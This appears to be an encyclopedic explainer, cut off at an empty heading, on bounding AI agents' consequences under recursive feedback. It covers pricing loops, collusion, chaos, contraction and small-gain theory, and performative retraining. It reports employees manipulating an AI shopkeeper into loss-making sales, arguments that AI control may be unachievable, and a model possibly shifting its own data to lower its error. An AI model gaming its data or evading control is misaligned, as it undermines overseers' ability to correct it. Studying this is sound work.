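# Bounding the consequences of AI agents under recursive feedback

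## What would it mean to bound an agent's consequences?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that pursues an objective by repeatedly observing its surroundings and choosing an action. A thermostat is an agent, and so is a language model that books travel by working through websites step by step. Bounding an agent's consequences means stating, before it acts, a limit on how much its actions can change the world.

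Feedback makes an agent's consequences hard to bound. Feedback occurs when an effect alters the process that produced it, and so alters later effects. Recursive feedback repeats this over many rounds, each starting from the result of the last, so a change too small to notice on the first day may be large by the hundredth. Researchers have proposed penalties on changing the world, short planning horizons, restrictions on what an agent may do, and mathematical proofs. We can't judge any of these without knowing what kind of limit it is meant to provide.

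### An agent that sets prices

Suppose the owner of a small-town grocery lets software set the price of peaches. Each morning the software reads the stock, yesterday's sales and the prices at two rival shops, then sets one price for the day, from $2 to $6 a kilo.

The situation on a given morning is the *state*, written s. The agent observes only part of the state and doesn't see, for example, how ripe the fruit is or what rule the rivals use to set their prices. The price it picks is the *action*, a. A *transition* function T takes the state and the action and gives the probabilities of tomorrow's states. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose a price based on what it observes, and its *reward* is the number it tries to make large, here the day's profit.

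Most agents of this kind count future rewards as well as today's, but at a reduced rate. With r₀ for today's profit, r₁ for tomorrow's and so on, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a dollar of profit thirty days away counts for about 4 cents; at γ = 0.99 it counts for about 74. The discount factor therefore sets a soft *horizon*, a distance beyond which the agent hardly cares. A designer can also set a hard one by cutting the sum off after a fixed number of days.

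This kind of patience affects whole markets as well as single plans. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) models sellers with different discount factors and finds that high prices are harder to sustain when one seller is less patient than the others. The impatient seller gains immediately from undercutting the others and gives less weight to the price war that follows.

Measuring the difference an agent made requires a *baseline*, a course of events to compare its action with. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of work on agents designed to change little, uses ∅ for an action that amounts to doing nothing. For the peach agent, ∅ might mean leaving yesterday's price on the sign. The agent uses its *world model*, its representation of how actions lead to outcomes, to work out a *predicted impact*, such as selling twelve more kilos if it cuts the price by ten cents.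 The *realised impact* is the difference the cut actually makes, including any effects the model left out.

With these terms a bound has a definite form. Let sₜ be the state on day t with the agent running, bₜ the state on the same day in the baseline, and D a measure of the difference between them. A bound is then a claim that

P( D(sₜ, bₜ) > B for some t ≤ H ) ≤ δ.

The probability that the difference exceeds B at any time up to day H is at most δ. For the grocery, the guarantee might be that, with 99% probability, no household in the town spends over $20 more on fruit over the next year than it would have without the agent. H is the horizon of the guarantee. It need not match the horizon of the agent's objective, since an agent that optimizes only for today's profit can still cause a rival shop to close next spring.

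### Aims, abilities and results

The inequality above limits an agent's consequences. Many safety measures instead limit what the agent is trying to achieve or what it is able to do, in the hope that its consequences will stay small.

Early work focused mostly on the risks from agents with modest aims and very large abilities. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the example of an AI told to filter the spam from one email account. A weak system would sort messages, but a sufficiently powerful one could also satisfy the instruction by shutting down the entire internet. The natural response is to restrict the agent's abilities as well as its aims. The peach agent seems well restricted in both respects, since it pursues one shop's profit on one fruit and can only write a number between 2 and 6.

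A real case from 2011 comes close to this. Michael Eisen, a biologist whose lab wanted another copy of a textbook on fruit flies, found two new copies on Amazon, each priced at well over a million dollars. He watched the listings and worked out the cause, as he recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), reprinted by the AI Incident Database. Once a day, one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to undercut it slightly. Some hours later, the other seller's software set its own price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own the book and needed the margin to buy a copy if someone ordered it. Both rules made commercial sense, and each program could only edit a listing, but together they raised the price to $23,698,655.93 before somebody stepped in.

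Nobody seems to have paid that price, so the episode did little harm. A simple ceiling of a few hundred dollars in either program would have stopped the climb, because the quantity that grew out of control was the price the programs set. The peach agent already has a ceiling. It keeps the shop from ever charging more than $6, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what the two rivals charge, whether one of them closes, or how much the town as a whole pays for fruit.

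Researchers have studied a wider result of this sort called algorithmic collusion, in which pricing programs arrive at prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews evidence that automated repricing is widespread on Amazon's marketplace, so much of the competition there is between programs. It also reports that in simulated markets, independent programs using Q-learning (a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each state) can settle on high prices without communicating. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes later experiments by Fish and colleagues, who tested whether agents built on large language models do the same. Every buyer in such a market would pay more, though each program's only goal is its own seller's profit. It is less clear how often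 this happens in real markets, because the studies typically use near-identical agents in highly simplified markets, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* points out.

The gap between aims and results also matters in arguments about far more powerful systems. In *The Control Problem*, an essay on whether anyone could keep a general AI safe indefinitely, Remmelt Ellen (2023) distinguishes a machine that "explicitly optimizes outputs toward not killing us" from one that "does not cause the deaths of all humans". The first phrase describes the machine's aim and the second describes the result, and evidence for one is at best indirect evidence for the other.

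### How an effect comes back

Feedback can be useful. A thermostat uses it to control a furnace, turning the furnace off when the sensor detects that the room is warm. The trouble comes from loops that the designer did not build or did not know about. An effect of the peach agent's price can come back to the agent by three routes.

One runs through physical processes. Suppose the price is slightly too high on Monday and a crate of peaches stays unsold. Mould starts in one peach and spreads to its neighbours, and the more fruit has rotted, the faster the rest rots. The loss grows even if the agent and the customers do nothing further.

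Another runs through the responses of people and other systems. Customers tell their friends about a bargain, and rivals match a price cut or increase. Sometimes people work out how the agent behaves and exploit it. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an experiment reported in 2025, a version of its Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, and its duties included setting prices. Anthropic later wrote that mischievous employees had goaded it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

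The last route is through the agent's own later choices. The price it sets today affects tomorrow's sales figures, which it uses to choose its next price. AIhub's *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of feedback. In *control feedback* the policy stays fixed and the agent only reacts to a new observation, as a thermostat does to a cold snap. In *behavioural feedback* the agent also learns, so the results of its past actions change the policy itself. Behavioural feedback can mislead a shop. If the peach agent raises its price, the thriftier customers leave. Its sales data are still accurate, but they now come only from the customers who stayed, who are less sensitive to price. The agent learns from them that higher prices lose few sales, so it raises the price again.

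This loop can affect more parts of newer agents. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, consider agents that can call outside tools, switch between control strategies or change their own objectives while running. They treat the physical surroundings, the agent's memory, its tool outputs and its adjustable design settings as one coupled system, in which each part can affect the others. They rank agents on five levels, from those that follow a fixed control rule to those that build their own control architecture and objectives as they run. Agents at the upper levels are harder to forecast, because predicting what one will do next month requires predicting how it will have changed by then.

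The routes often connect. For example, a price rise leaves fruit unsold, the fruit rots, and the owner orders less. A rival then sees the empty shelf and raises its own price, which the agent reads the next morning.

### Which effects, and how early

Whether anyone can bound the agent's consequences depends on which effects are relevant, and so on what D in the inequality should measure. It also depends on whether anyone can determine those effects early enough to act on them.

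Early research on low-impact AI already showed the need to choose which effects count. Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Levinstein proposed subtracting a penalty for changing the world from an agent's objective, in a paper written in 2015 and posted online in 2017. They immediately faced the problem that everything changes the world. Switching an agent on leaves particles in different places than leaving it off would, and the differences grow with time. If D counts particles, every action breaks the bound, including doing nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein said they wanted "no important impact", but importance is not a physical quantity. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls the choice of variables "value-laden" for this reason. Even the modest bound on household fruit spending depends on a value judgment, because it counts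 effects on shoppers but omits effects on rival shopkeepers and the people who grow the peaches.

Once the choice is made, someone still has to foresee the effect. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" only for what happens beforehand or in real time, so a correct explanation that arrives afterwards doesn't count. The fly book shows that the information needed to foresee an effect can exist without helping anyone prevent it. Each round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. At one round a day, that turns $135 into more than $23 million in a little over seven weeks. Anyone with both multipliers could have predicted this with a pocket calculator, but each seller had chosen only one of them. Eisen, an outsider with no stake in the sale, got both by reloading the page.

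The sellers' correction also worked despite coming late, because the prices could still be reversed. On April 19, the day after the peak, one price fell to $106.23 and the other followed it down to $134.97. If the loop had bankrupted a rival shop or led a grower to cut down an orchard, a correction after seven weeks would have come too late. So whether a correction comes early enough depends on when the effect becomes irreversible as well as on how fast it grows.

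Simulation is an obvious way to gain time. *Long-Term Risks in ML Systems* describes FairSense, a tool presented in 2025. Before a system is deployed, FairSense simulates many possible futures and tests which design choices or outside conditions affect them most, so that operators know what to monitor. For the grocery, such a simulation might identify the rivals' pricing rule, but only if the model included rivals that change their prices in response to the grocery's. A simulation that kept the other shops' prices fixed would predict a small, harmless impact because it left out those responses.

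Some proposals, including those of Armstrong and Levinstein and of Naiff and Goel, answer both questions by counting only the effects that the agent could have predicted, because no one can hold an agent responsible for the chaotic consequences of every movement it makes. An objection on Arbital is that this rule seems to confuse the world with the agent's picture of the world, which raises the question of whether releasing poison would be acceptable as long as one did not know who would be hurt. Similarly, if a pricing agent had no model of its rivals, the rule would not count their reactions to its prices, because the agent could not have predicted them.

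Some later writers doubt that the second question has a favourable answer for very capable systems. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy gathered impossibility results that might apply to control, and in the journal version he wrote that nobody had published a rigorous argument that the problem is solvable even in principle. Ellen's essay describes control as a loop in which a system must detect effects, model them, simulate where they lead, compare the outcome with what is wanted and correct it, and argues that errors at each step multiply. In June 2025, a *Limits to Control* workshop in Louisville, Kentucky, considered whether control mechanisms can keep an AI's effects stable or eventually give way to "runaway impacts". In the discussion below *The Control Problem*, one reader accepted much of the worry but argued that the considerations showed at best that control was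 unachievable in practice, and did not prove it impossible.

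## When does a small effect die out, and when does it grow?

The simplest feedback loop multiplies an effect by the same number on every round. If x(t) is the size of the effect after t rounds, then

x(t+1) = g · x(t), so that x(t) = gᵗ · x(0).

The number g is the *loop gain*. Suppose the peach agent prices ten cents too high one morning, a rival copies part of the mistake, and the agent responds to the rival the next day. If that response makes the agent's price nine cents too high, g is 0.9 and the mistake fades. If it makes the price eleven cents too high, g is 1.1 and the mistake grows. The table shows how an effect that starts at size 1 changes.

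| Loop gain | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.64 | 145 |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 117 | 5 × 10²⁰ |

Gains of 0.99 and 1.01 lead to opposite outcomes, but they are hard to tell apart early on. If the true gain is exactly 1 and the measurement at round ten is off by 10%, the estimated gain is about 0.99 or 1.01. Watching for longer improves the estimate, but the effect continues in the meantime.

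Agents also rarely act just once. If the agent adds a push of size e on every round, the loop becomes x(t+1) = g · x(t) + e. For g between 0 and 1, the effect settles at

e / (1 − g),

because at that size the amount that fades each round equals the amount the agent adds. A push of one cent a day settles at ten cents when g is 0.9 and at a dollar when g is 0.99. At g = 1 nothing fades and the total rises by a cent every day. Above 1 it grows exponentially.

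The two programs that priced the fly book had a loop gain of about 1.268. If the higher-priced seller had matched the other's price, the gain would have been 0.9983 and both prices would have fallen slowly.

With more than one quantity in the loop, an effect can also grow before it dies out. Suppose two quantities each lose a tenth of their size per round, and the first also adds twice its own size to the second. A change of 1 in the first raises the second to nearly 8 by the ninth round, after which both fade toward zero. A test that ended during the early rounds would wrongly suggest that the effect keeps growing.

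### Chaos and the forecast limit

Growth in the linear loop has no limit. In a chaotic system, every state stays within fixed limits, but small differences between states still grow. *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) gives an example that can be worked by hand. The rule starts with a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below ½, it is doubled; if it is above ½, it is subtracted from 1 and the result is doubled. The answer is also between 0 and 1, so the rule can be repeated forever. But a tiny gap between two starting numbers doubles at each step, so after k steps it is 2ᵏ times as large, as long as it stays small. After about twenty steps, starting numbers a millionth apart give unrelated results.

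The *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, is the average rate of this growth: a small gap widens in proportion to e^(λt). In Lorenz's rule λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. A forecast stops being useful when the initial error has grown to the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, which happens at

T = (1/λ) · ln(tolerance / initial error).

With a tolerance of 0.1 and an initial error of one millionth, the forecast lasts about 16.6 steps. An instrument a thousand times more precise extends it to 26.6. Each further thousandfold improvement adds only about ten more steps, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the error.

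The *Lyapunov time*, 1/λ, is the time a gap takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) reports a convention that meaningful predictions last no longer than two or three Lyapunov times. An error grows roughly 7 to 20 times over that period, so the convention fits cases where the measurements are only moderately finer than the tolerance. The 16.6 steps above come to more than eleven Lyapunov times because the starting error was so small.

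Lorenz arrived at his doubling rule while studying convection, the circulation in a layer of fluid heated from below. His model had three equations, for the strength of the circulation, the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and the distortion of the vertical temperature profile. From about step 85 to step 1,650 of his computer run, the fluid oscillated around a steady circulation, and at first the swings grew almost too slowly to detect. After that the fluid began to reverse direction at irregular intervals, which the first few hundred steps had given little reason to expect.

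Lorenz (1963) concluded that nobody can predict the sufficiently distant future of such a system without knowing its present state exactly. He did not know how distant that was for the atmosphere, and wrote that it could be "a few days or a few centuries". The theory does not give the rate at which small differences grow, as Lorenz (1975) pointed out again. Researchers estimate that rate by running a model twice from slightly different starting points and measuring how fast the two runs separate.

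### How long the limit is for weather

According to the formula for T, better measurements always give some extra time. In 1969 Lorenz proposed that for a flow with many scales of motion, like the atmosphere, further improvements eventually add almost no time. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* summarises his reasoning: errors double faster at smaller scales, and they spread from smaller scales to larger ones. In his model, individual cumulus clouds could be forecast about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead, and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

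ECMWF (2017), the European weather forecasting centre, gives a short argument for why the total is finite. Write k for the wavenumber of an eddy, which is larger for smaller eddies, and E(k) for the kinetic energy at that scale. The time an error needs to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large is roughly

t(k) = k^(−3/2) · E(k)^(−1/2).

If E(k) falls off as k^(−p), this time is proportional to k^((p−3)/2). With p = 5/3, a common value for turbulence, each step up the scale takes 0.63 times as long as the next larger one. The total, in units of the last step, is 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …, which never exceeds about 2.7 however many terms there are. So if the last step takes two days, an error reaches the largest scale in less than five and a half days, however small the eddy it starts in. If p is 3 or more, the sum grows without limit as smaller eddies are included, so better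 measurements keep extending the forecast.

*Chaotic Hamiltonian dynamics of surface air temperature* (2018) calls predictability *smooth* if reducing the initial error can extend the forecast indefinitely, and *rough* if it can't. Meteorologists have generally assumed that weather is rough, with a forecast limit of about two weeks, but the paper argues that daily surface temperature is smooth over the periods it studied.

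The best-known recent estimate comes from *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (Zhang and Emanuel, 2019). They ran high-resolution global models from nearly identical starting points and estimated that day-to-day midlatitude weather can currently be forecast usefully about ten days ahead. Cutting the uncertainty in the starting conditions to a tenth would extend this by up to five days, but by much less for thunderstorms. In a Penn State announcement, Fuqing Zhang put the limit at about two weeks on average. Other meteorologists questioned the methods, and *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) answers their objections.

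Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week limit more directly in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They trace the figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, whose early model doubled errors every five days. They took 732 starting states from 2020 and adjusted each one until GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, reproduced the weather that followed. Average error at ten days fell by 86%. In 61 cases adjusted over a longer period, the forecasts still had some skill at 33 days. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly.

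This method needs the later weather as an input, so it shows that good starting states exist, but forecasters can't use it to find them. Some of the improvement came from correcting GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same adjusted states to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Still, the forecasts followed the real atmosphere for weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a strict two-week limit on large-scale weather. Durran and Gingrich (2014) had earlier studied two winter storms and suggested that errors at large scales, rather than in the smallest eddies, may often limit forecasts over distances of 10 to 1,000 kilometres.

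Machine-learning weather models pose a separate problem for predicting an agent's impact, because they can forecast well and still miss how fast very small errors grow. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report this in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. The researchers attribute both the good forecasts and the missing error growth to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version that advances one hour at a time, errors grew more as they do in physics-based models, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. In a simpler test system, a network trained only on the slow variables had a Lyapunov exponent (the rate at which small errors grow) about one-eighth of the correct value for those variables, yet it forecast them better than a network trained on all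 the variables. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four newer models also reproduce the rapid early growth poorly.

The usual way to compute a predicted impact is to run a world model with and without the action and compare the results. These findings suggest a world model can forecast well and still badly underestimate how quickly the two runs should separate. If its exponent is eight times too small, the formula for T gives a forecast limit eight times too long.

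### Changes that stay within limits and changes that last

A damped effect shrinks to near zero, and a forecaster can say roughly when. Steady amplification can do much more damage, but it is just as predictable if the forecaster knows the gain, as with the fly book. In a chaotic system, the details become unpredictable while the overall limits stay fixed. For example, under Lorenz's doubling rule, two sequences can never be more than 1 apart.

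A small disturbance may eventually change the weather, such as which days in July are wet, without necessarily changing the climate, such as how much rain July usually gets. Lorenz noted that the statistics of turbulence often behave regularly even when the details don't. So if D, the measure of difference in the bound, compares daily weather, the only bound that holds far ahead may be the full range of possible weather. A much tighter bound may hold if D compares thirty-year averages. A later section discusses whether merely changing which days are wet should count as an impact at all.

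An action can also change the conditions that produce the statistics. In Lorenz's convection model, a number r represents how strongly the fluid is heated. Below r = 1, any small motion dies out. At r = 1, two steady circulations become possible, turning in opposite directions, and at r = 24.74 both become unstable. As r rises further, chaotic and periodic behaviour are intermixed, according to lecture notes from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. A slight increase in heating does little at most values of r, but near one of these thresholds it can completely change how the fluid behaves.

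For r slightly above 1, the model also shows *path dependence*, meaning the outcome depends on history, not only on present conditions. If the fluid starts at rest, a tiny push determines which way it turns, and it keeps turning that way after the push ends. The heating is the same in either case, so knowing the heating is not enough to tell which way the fluid is turning.

Thresholds can be hard to see coming. Consider a loop in which the gain rises with the size of the effect:

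x(t+1) = x(t)² + e.

Without a push, any effect between 0 and 1 dies out, and small ones die out very quickly. With a steady push of 0.24, an effect starting from x = 0 settles at 0.4. With a steady push of 0.26, the effect looks similar for a while. After ten rounds it is 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the smaller push. It reaches 0.60 after twenty rounds, passes 1 on round 27 and reaches 265 on round 32. Stopping the push on round 26 would let the effect die out, but round 27 would be too late, because any effect larger than 1 keeps growing by itself.

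Shops can have thresholds too. Suppose a rival grocer has $3,000 in reserve and loses $100 a day during a price war. The shop can recover if the war ends after 29 days, but if it lasts 31, the shop will have closed, and returning peaches to their old price won't reopen it.

### Conditions under which a bound holds

Control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that studies systems with feedback, has several conditions that rule out this kind of growth. *Contraction* is the closest match to the comparison between an agent and a baseline. Let f be the rule that turns today's state into tomorrow's, and suppose that for every pair of states s and b,

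|f(s) − f(b)| ≤ c · |s − b|, with c < 1.

Any two courses of events then move closer together unless something keeps pushing them apart. If the agent can shift the next day's state by at most d, then on every day t

D(sₜ, bₜ) ≤ cᵗ · D(s₀, b₀) + d / (1 − c).

This limit has the same form as the one for the linear loop, but it also covers nonlinear systems. It holds with certainty for as long as the condition does. For systems in continuous time, *Neural Contraction Metrics for Robust Estimation and Control* (2020) gives a matching result. If gaps shrink at rate α and disturbances never exceed d, the gap ends up no larger than d/α times a factor that depends on how distance is measured.

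Whether a system passes the contraction test can depend on how distance is measured. The pair of quantities in which one effect grew nearly eightfold before dying out fails the test if both quantities count equally. It passes if each unit of the driving quantity counts forty times as much as a unit of the other, because the weighted gap then shrinks by at least 5% per round. This weighting loosens the bound, since a small change in the driving quantity now counts as a large initial gap.

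With random disturbances, the guarantee holds only on average. *A Contraction Theory Approach to Stochastic Incremental Stability* (2007) bounds the mean square distance between two courses of events using the strength of the noise and the contraction rate. By a standard inequality, the probability that the gap exceeds B on a given day is at most that mean square divided by B². The probability that it exceeds B on at least one of H days is at most the sum of these daily bounds, so the guarantee weakens as H grows.

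Using contraction requires knowing the largest c over every pair of states the system might reach, and the largest possible d. An average from ordinary days isn't enough. For example, the squared loop contracts when x is below 0.4, but data from that range wouldn't show what happens above 1.

*Input-to-state stability* is a related condition that measures the distance from a resting state instead of the distance between two courses of events. If u is the outside input, the condition is

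|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |u|).

The β term is what remains of the starting disturbance, and it fades to zero with time. The γ term is zero when there is no input and grows with the input, so a small input can have only a small lasting effect. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* presents the condition as the nonlinear version of a finite gain. For the linear loop with g between 0 and 1, β is gᵗ · |x(0)| and γ is e/(1 − g).

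A system can settle down from any starting point without input and still fail this condition. Dashkovskiy (2025), in *Introduction to input-to-state stability*, warns that a nonlinear system that is stable without input may not stay bounded when it receives one. For example, in the system x(t+1) = (0.9 + u) · x(t), every effect dies out when u = 0. When u is held at 0.2, the gain is 1.1 and every effect grows without limit, because the input changes the gain instead of adding to the state. To apply the condition, an engineer therefore needs to know γ, an upper limit on the input, and every way the input acts on the system.

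Contraction is more convenient when the baseline keeps changing, as a town's fruit market does. The tutorial *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) explains that contraction gives explicit error bounds around a moving target and leads to simple proofs of input-to-state stability.

Both conditions need a limit on the disturbance, which is difficult to give when the disturbance comes from another system that is itself responding. The *small-gain theorem* deals with this case. Suppose two systems each satisfy input-to-state stability, and each one's state is the other's input. Once the starting disturbances have faded, and with constant gains γ₁ and γ₂ and outside pushes e₁ and e₂,

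|x₁| ≤ γ₁|x₂| + e₁ and |x₂| ≤ γ₂|x₁| + e₂.

Substituting one into the other gives

|x₁| ≤ (e₁ + γ₁e₂) / (1 − γ₁γ₂), provided that γ₁γ₂ < 1.

*Input-to-State Stability, integral Input-to-State Stability, and L2-Gain Properties* (2014) gives γ₁γ₂ < 1 as the classical form of the condition. One system may amplify what it receives, as long as the other damps it enough. For example, if the gains are 2 and 0.4 and only the first system receives a push of 1, the effect on that system stays below 5. For gains that vary with size, the condition is roughly that γ₁(γ₂(z)) < z for every z above zero, with some margin. *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (2024) gives versions of the theorem for two systems and for larger networks. If the condition fails, the effect may still die out, because the gains describe worst cases and don't account for responses that cancel each other.

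In a network, checking each pair of systems isn't enough. *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) puts all the gains in a matrix, with one entry for each system's influence on another. For constant gains, its condition is that the matrix's *spectral radius* is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which the network multiplies an effect per round in the long run.

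Suppose each shop in a town responds to every other shop's price changes with a gain of 0.4. The product of the gains between any two shops is 0.16, so every pair passes the pairwise test of having a product below 1. With three shops, the spectral radius is 0.8, which is also below 1, so the condition holds. If a fourth shop opens and responds the same way, the spectral radius rises to 1.2. Every pair still passes the pairwise test, but a small price change now grows by a fifth each round if all the responses push prices in the same direction.

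## What happens when people, other systems and the agent itself respond?

The four shops at the end of the last section follow fixed rules. With behavioural feedback the rules change too, as when a company retrains a model on data that its own predictions have altered. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

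A prediction can also lead people to prevent the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), describes US school districts that predict which students may not graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, the students graduate, as the schools intended, and the prediction turns out to be wrong.

### Retraining on data the model has changed

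Suppose the grocer uses a model to forecast how many kilos of peaches will sell each day, and builds a bigger display when the forecast is high. Without a forecast the shop sells μ kilos a day on average, and each kilo in the forecast θ adds ε kilos to sales. Retraining sets the new forecast to the average sales under the old one:

θ(t+1) = μ + ε · θ(t).

This is the linear loop with a steady push, so for ε between 0 and 1 the forecast settles at

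μ / (1 − ε).

With μ = 20 and ε = 0.5, successive forecasts are 20, 30, 35 and 37.5, and they approach 40. At 40 the forecast is right on average, but half of the sales happen because of it. With ε = 0.9 the forecast would settle at 200, ten times what the shop would sell without it. A loop that settles can therefore have a large effect even when its forecasts are accurate. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, regardless of how the predictions influence the data, but shows that these accurate predictions are often undesirable.

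Perdomo and colleagues' 2020 paper gives a convergence condition for a much wider class of models. It uses three numbers.

- The *sensitivity*, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the parameters of two models differ by one unit, the populations they produce differ by at most ε. The difference between two populations is the smallest average distance the data points would have to move to turn one into the other.
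- The *smoothness*, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss (the model's error score) can change. The slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data.
- The *strong convexity*, m, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves. Moving the parameters by one unit changes the slope by at least m, so the loss has one well-defined lowest point.

Retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

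ε < m / β.

To see why, suppose the model in use changes by one unit. The data shift by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. The slope changes by at least m for each unit the parameters move, so the new lowest point is at most εβ/m units from the old one. The loop gain is therefore at most εβ/m, which the condition keeps below 1. For the peach forecast with squared error, β equals m, so the condition becomes ε < 1.

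A stable model has the lowest error on the data it produces, but another model may have an even lower error on the data that it produces itself. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that has two settings, one favouring heads and the other tails, and that becomes more biased as the model predicts more bias. Take μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, so that on the heads setting the coin lands heads 60% of the time if the model predicts no bias. Retraining settles on a predicted bias of μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143, which raises the chance of heads to about 64%. The lowest error comes at a predicted bias of μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25, where the chance is 67.5%, because a more biased coin is easier to predict. The section on short horizons discusses whether a system would learn to shift its own data like this. The lowest-error model is also harder to find. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that finding it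 requires knowing how the population would respond to every possible model, while checking that a model is stable requires only the data from that model.

If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, between −0.5 and 0.5, an outcome equal to εθ, and a loss equal to the outcome times θ. For a fixed outcome, the loss is a straight line in θ, so m is zero. When θ is 0.5, the outcome is positive and retraining sets θ to −0.5. The outcome is then negative, and retraining sets θ back to 0.5. θ alternates between these values forever, even if ε is a millionth.

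Sharp thresholds cause similar swings. If a navigation app sends every driver down whichever road it predicts will be faster, that road jams. The retrained app sends everyone down the other road, and the next retraining reverses the advice again. No finite ε bounds this response, because a tiny change in the prediction can move all the traffic. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice, because decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

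Perdomo and colleagues also tested retraining in a simulation of loan applications. They trained a model on 18,357 records from a public credit dataset to predict who would default. After each retraining, the simulated applicants changed three of their ten features, including their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. The parameter ε set the size of these changes. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large.

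The simulation also showed that the theory's convergence condition can be stricter than necessary. In a second version, the model took one small step toward the new minimum each round instead of going all the way. None of the values of ε the researchers tried met the condition for this version, but it still converged at the smaller ones. The credit records were real, but the researchers wrote the rule for how applicants respond, so a bank can't learn from the experiment what ε is among its own customers.

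Several models may influence the same population. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) builds on a result that such models converge to one shared equilibrium when repeatedly retrained, given suitable limits on sensitivity and curvature. With one model, the condition reduces to ε < m/β.

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the basic theory treats the population as reacting to each model as if it were the first. But a model's effects on people may last even after its parameters settle. For example, if a high interest rate pushes a borrower into default, that default stays on record after the bank changes its model.

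### When the feedback is strong

Recommendation systems may have much stronger feedback than the convergence condition allows. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to those with high predictions. Let s be the viewing time that comes from the video's own quality, f the predicted time, and g the extra viewing per minute of prediction. Actual viewing time is then s + g·f. As with the peach forecast, plain retraining settles at s/(1 − g) for g between 0 and 1. For g of 1 or more, the predictions grow without limit.

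*Regularisation*, which adds a penalty for large predictions to the loss, can stop this growth. Engineers normally use it to keep a model from fitting noise. With a penalty of strength δ, retraining becomes

f(t+1) = (s + g · f(t)) / (1 + δ).

The loop gain falls to g/(1 + δ), so a large enough δ makes the loop settle however strong the positive feedback is. If g is the same for every video, the settled predictions also rank videos by their quality, s.

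That ranking can fail when some videos benefit more from prominence than others. Suppose video A would get 10 minutes of viewing on its quality alone and has a gain of 0.2, while video B would get 8 minutes and has a gain of 0.6. Plain retraining settles at 12.5 minutes for A and 20 for B. Both predictions are accurate, but the worse video ranks first. A penalty of δ = 2 restores the right order but makes the predictions far too low. They fall to about 3.6 minutes for A and 3.3 for B, while people would watch for about 10.7 and 10 minutes.

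Hardt also studies *normalisation*, which rescales all the predictions after each retraining so that only their relative sizes matter. If quality contributes 10% of the response and the model's own ranking contributes 90%, a measure of the gap between the predictions and true quality shrinks by at least a tenth each round, so less than a tenth of it remains after 22 rounds. This result again assumes that the feedback affects every item equally.

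The same theory shows how to measure the gain early. In the peach example, the forecast rises by 10 kilos on the first retraining and by 5 on the second. Dividing the second change by the first gives the gain, 0.5, and the grocer can then calculate the final value of 40 without waiting for it. The method also works if the gain is above 1, when waiting would be dangerous.

However, it requires all other conditions to stay constant. If ordinary demand rose by 5 kilos between the two retrainings, the forecast would rise by 10 both times. The estimated gain would be 1, and the grocer would wrongly conclude that the loop never settles. Hardt notes that when conditions vary over time, the ratio of changes no longer isolates the feedback. These results are proofs about models with unlimited data, and Hardt did not test them on a real platform.

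### Models trained on earlier models' output

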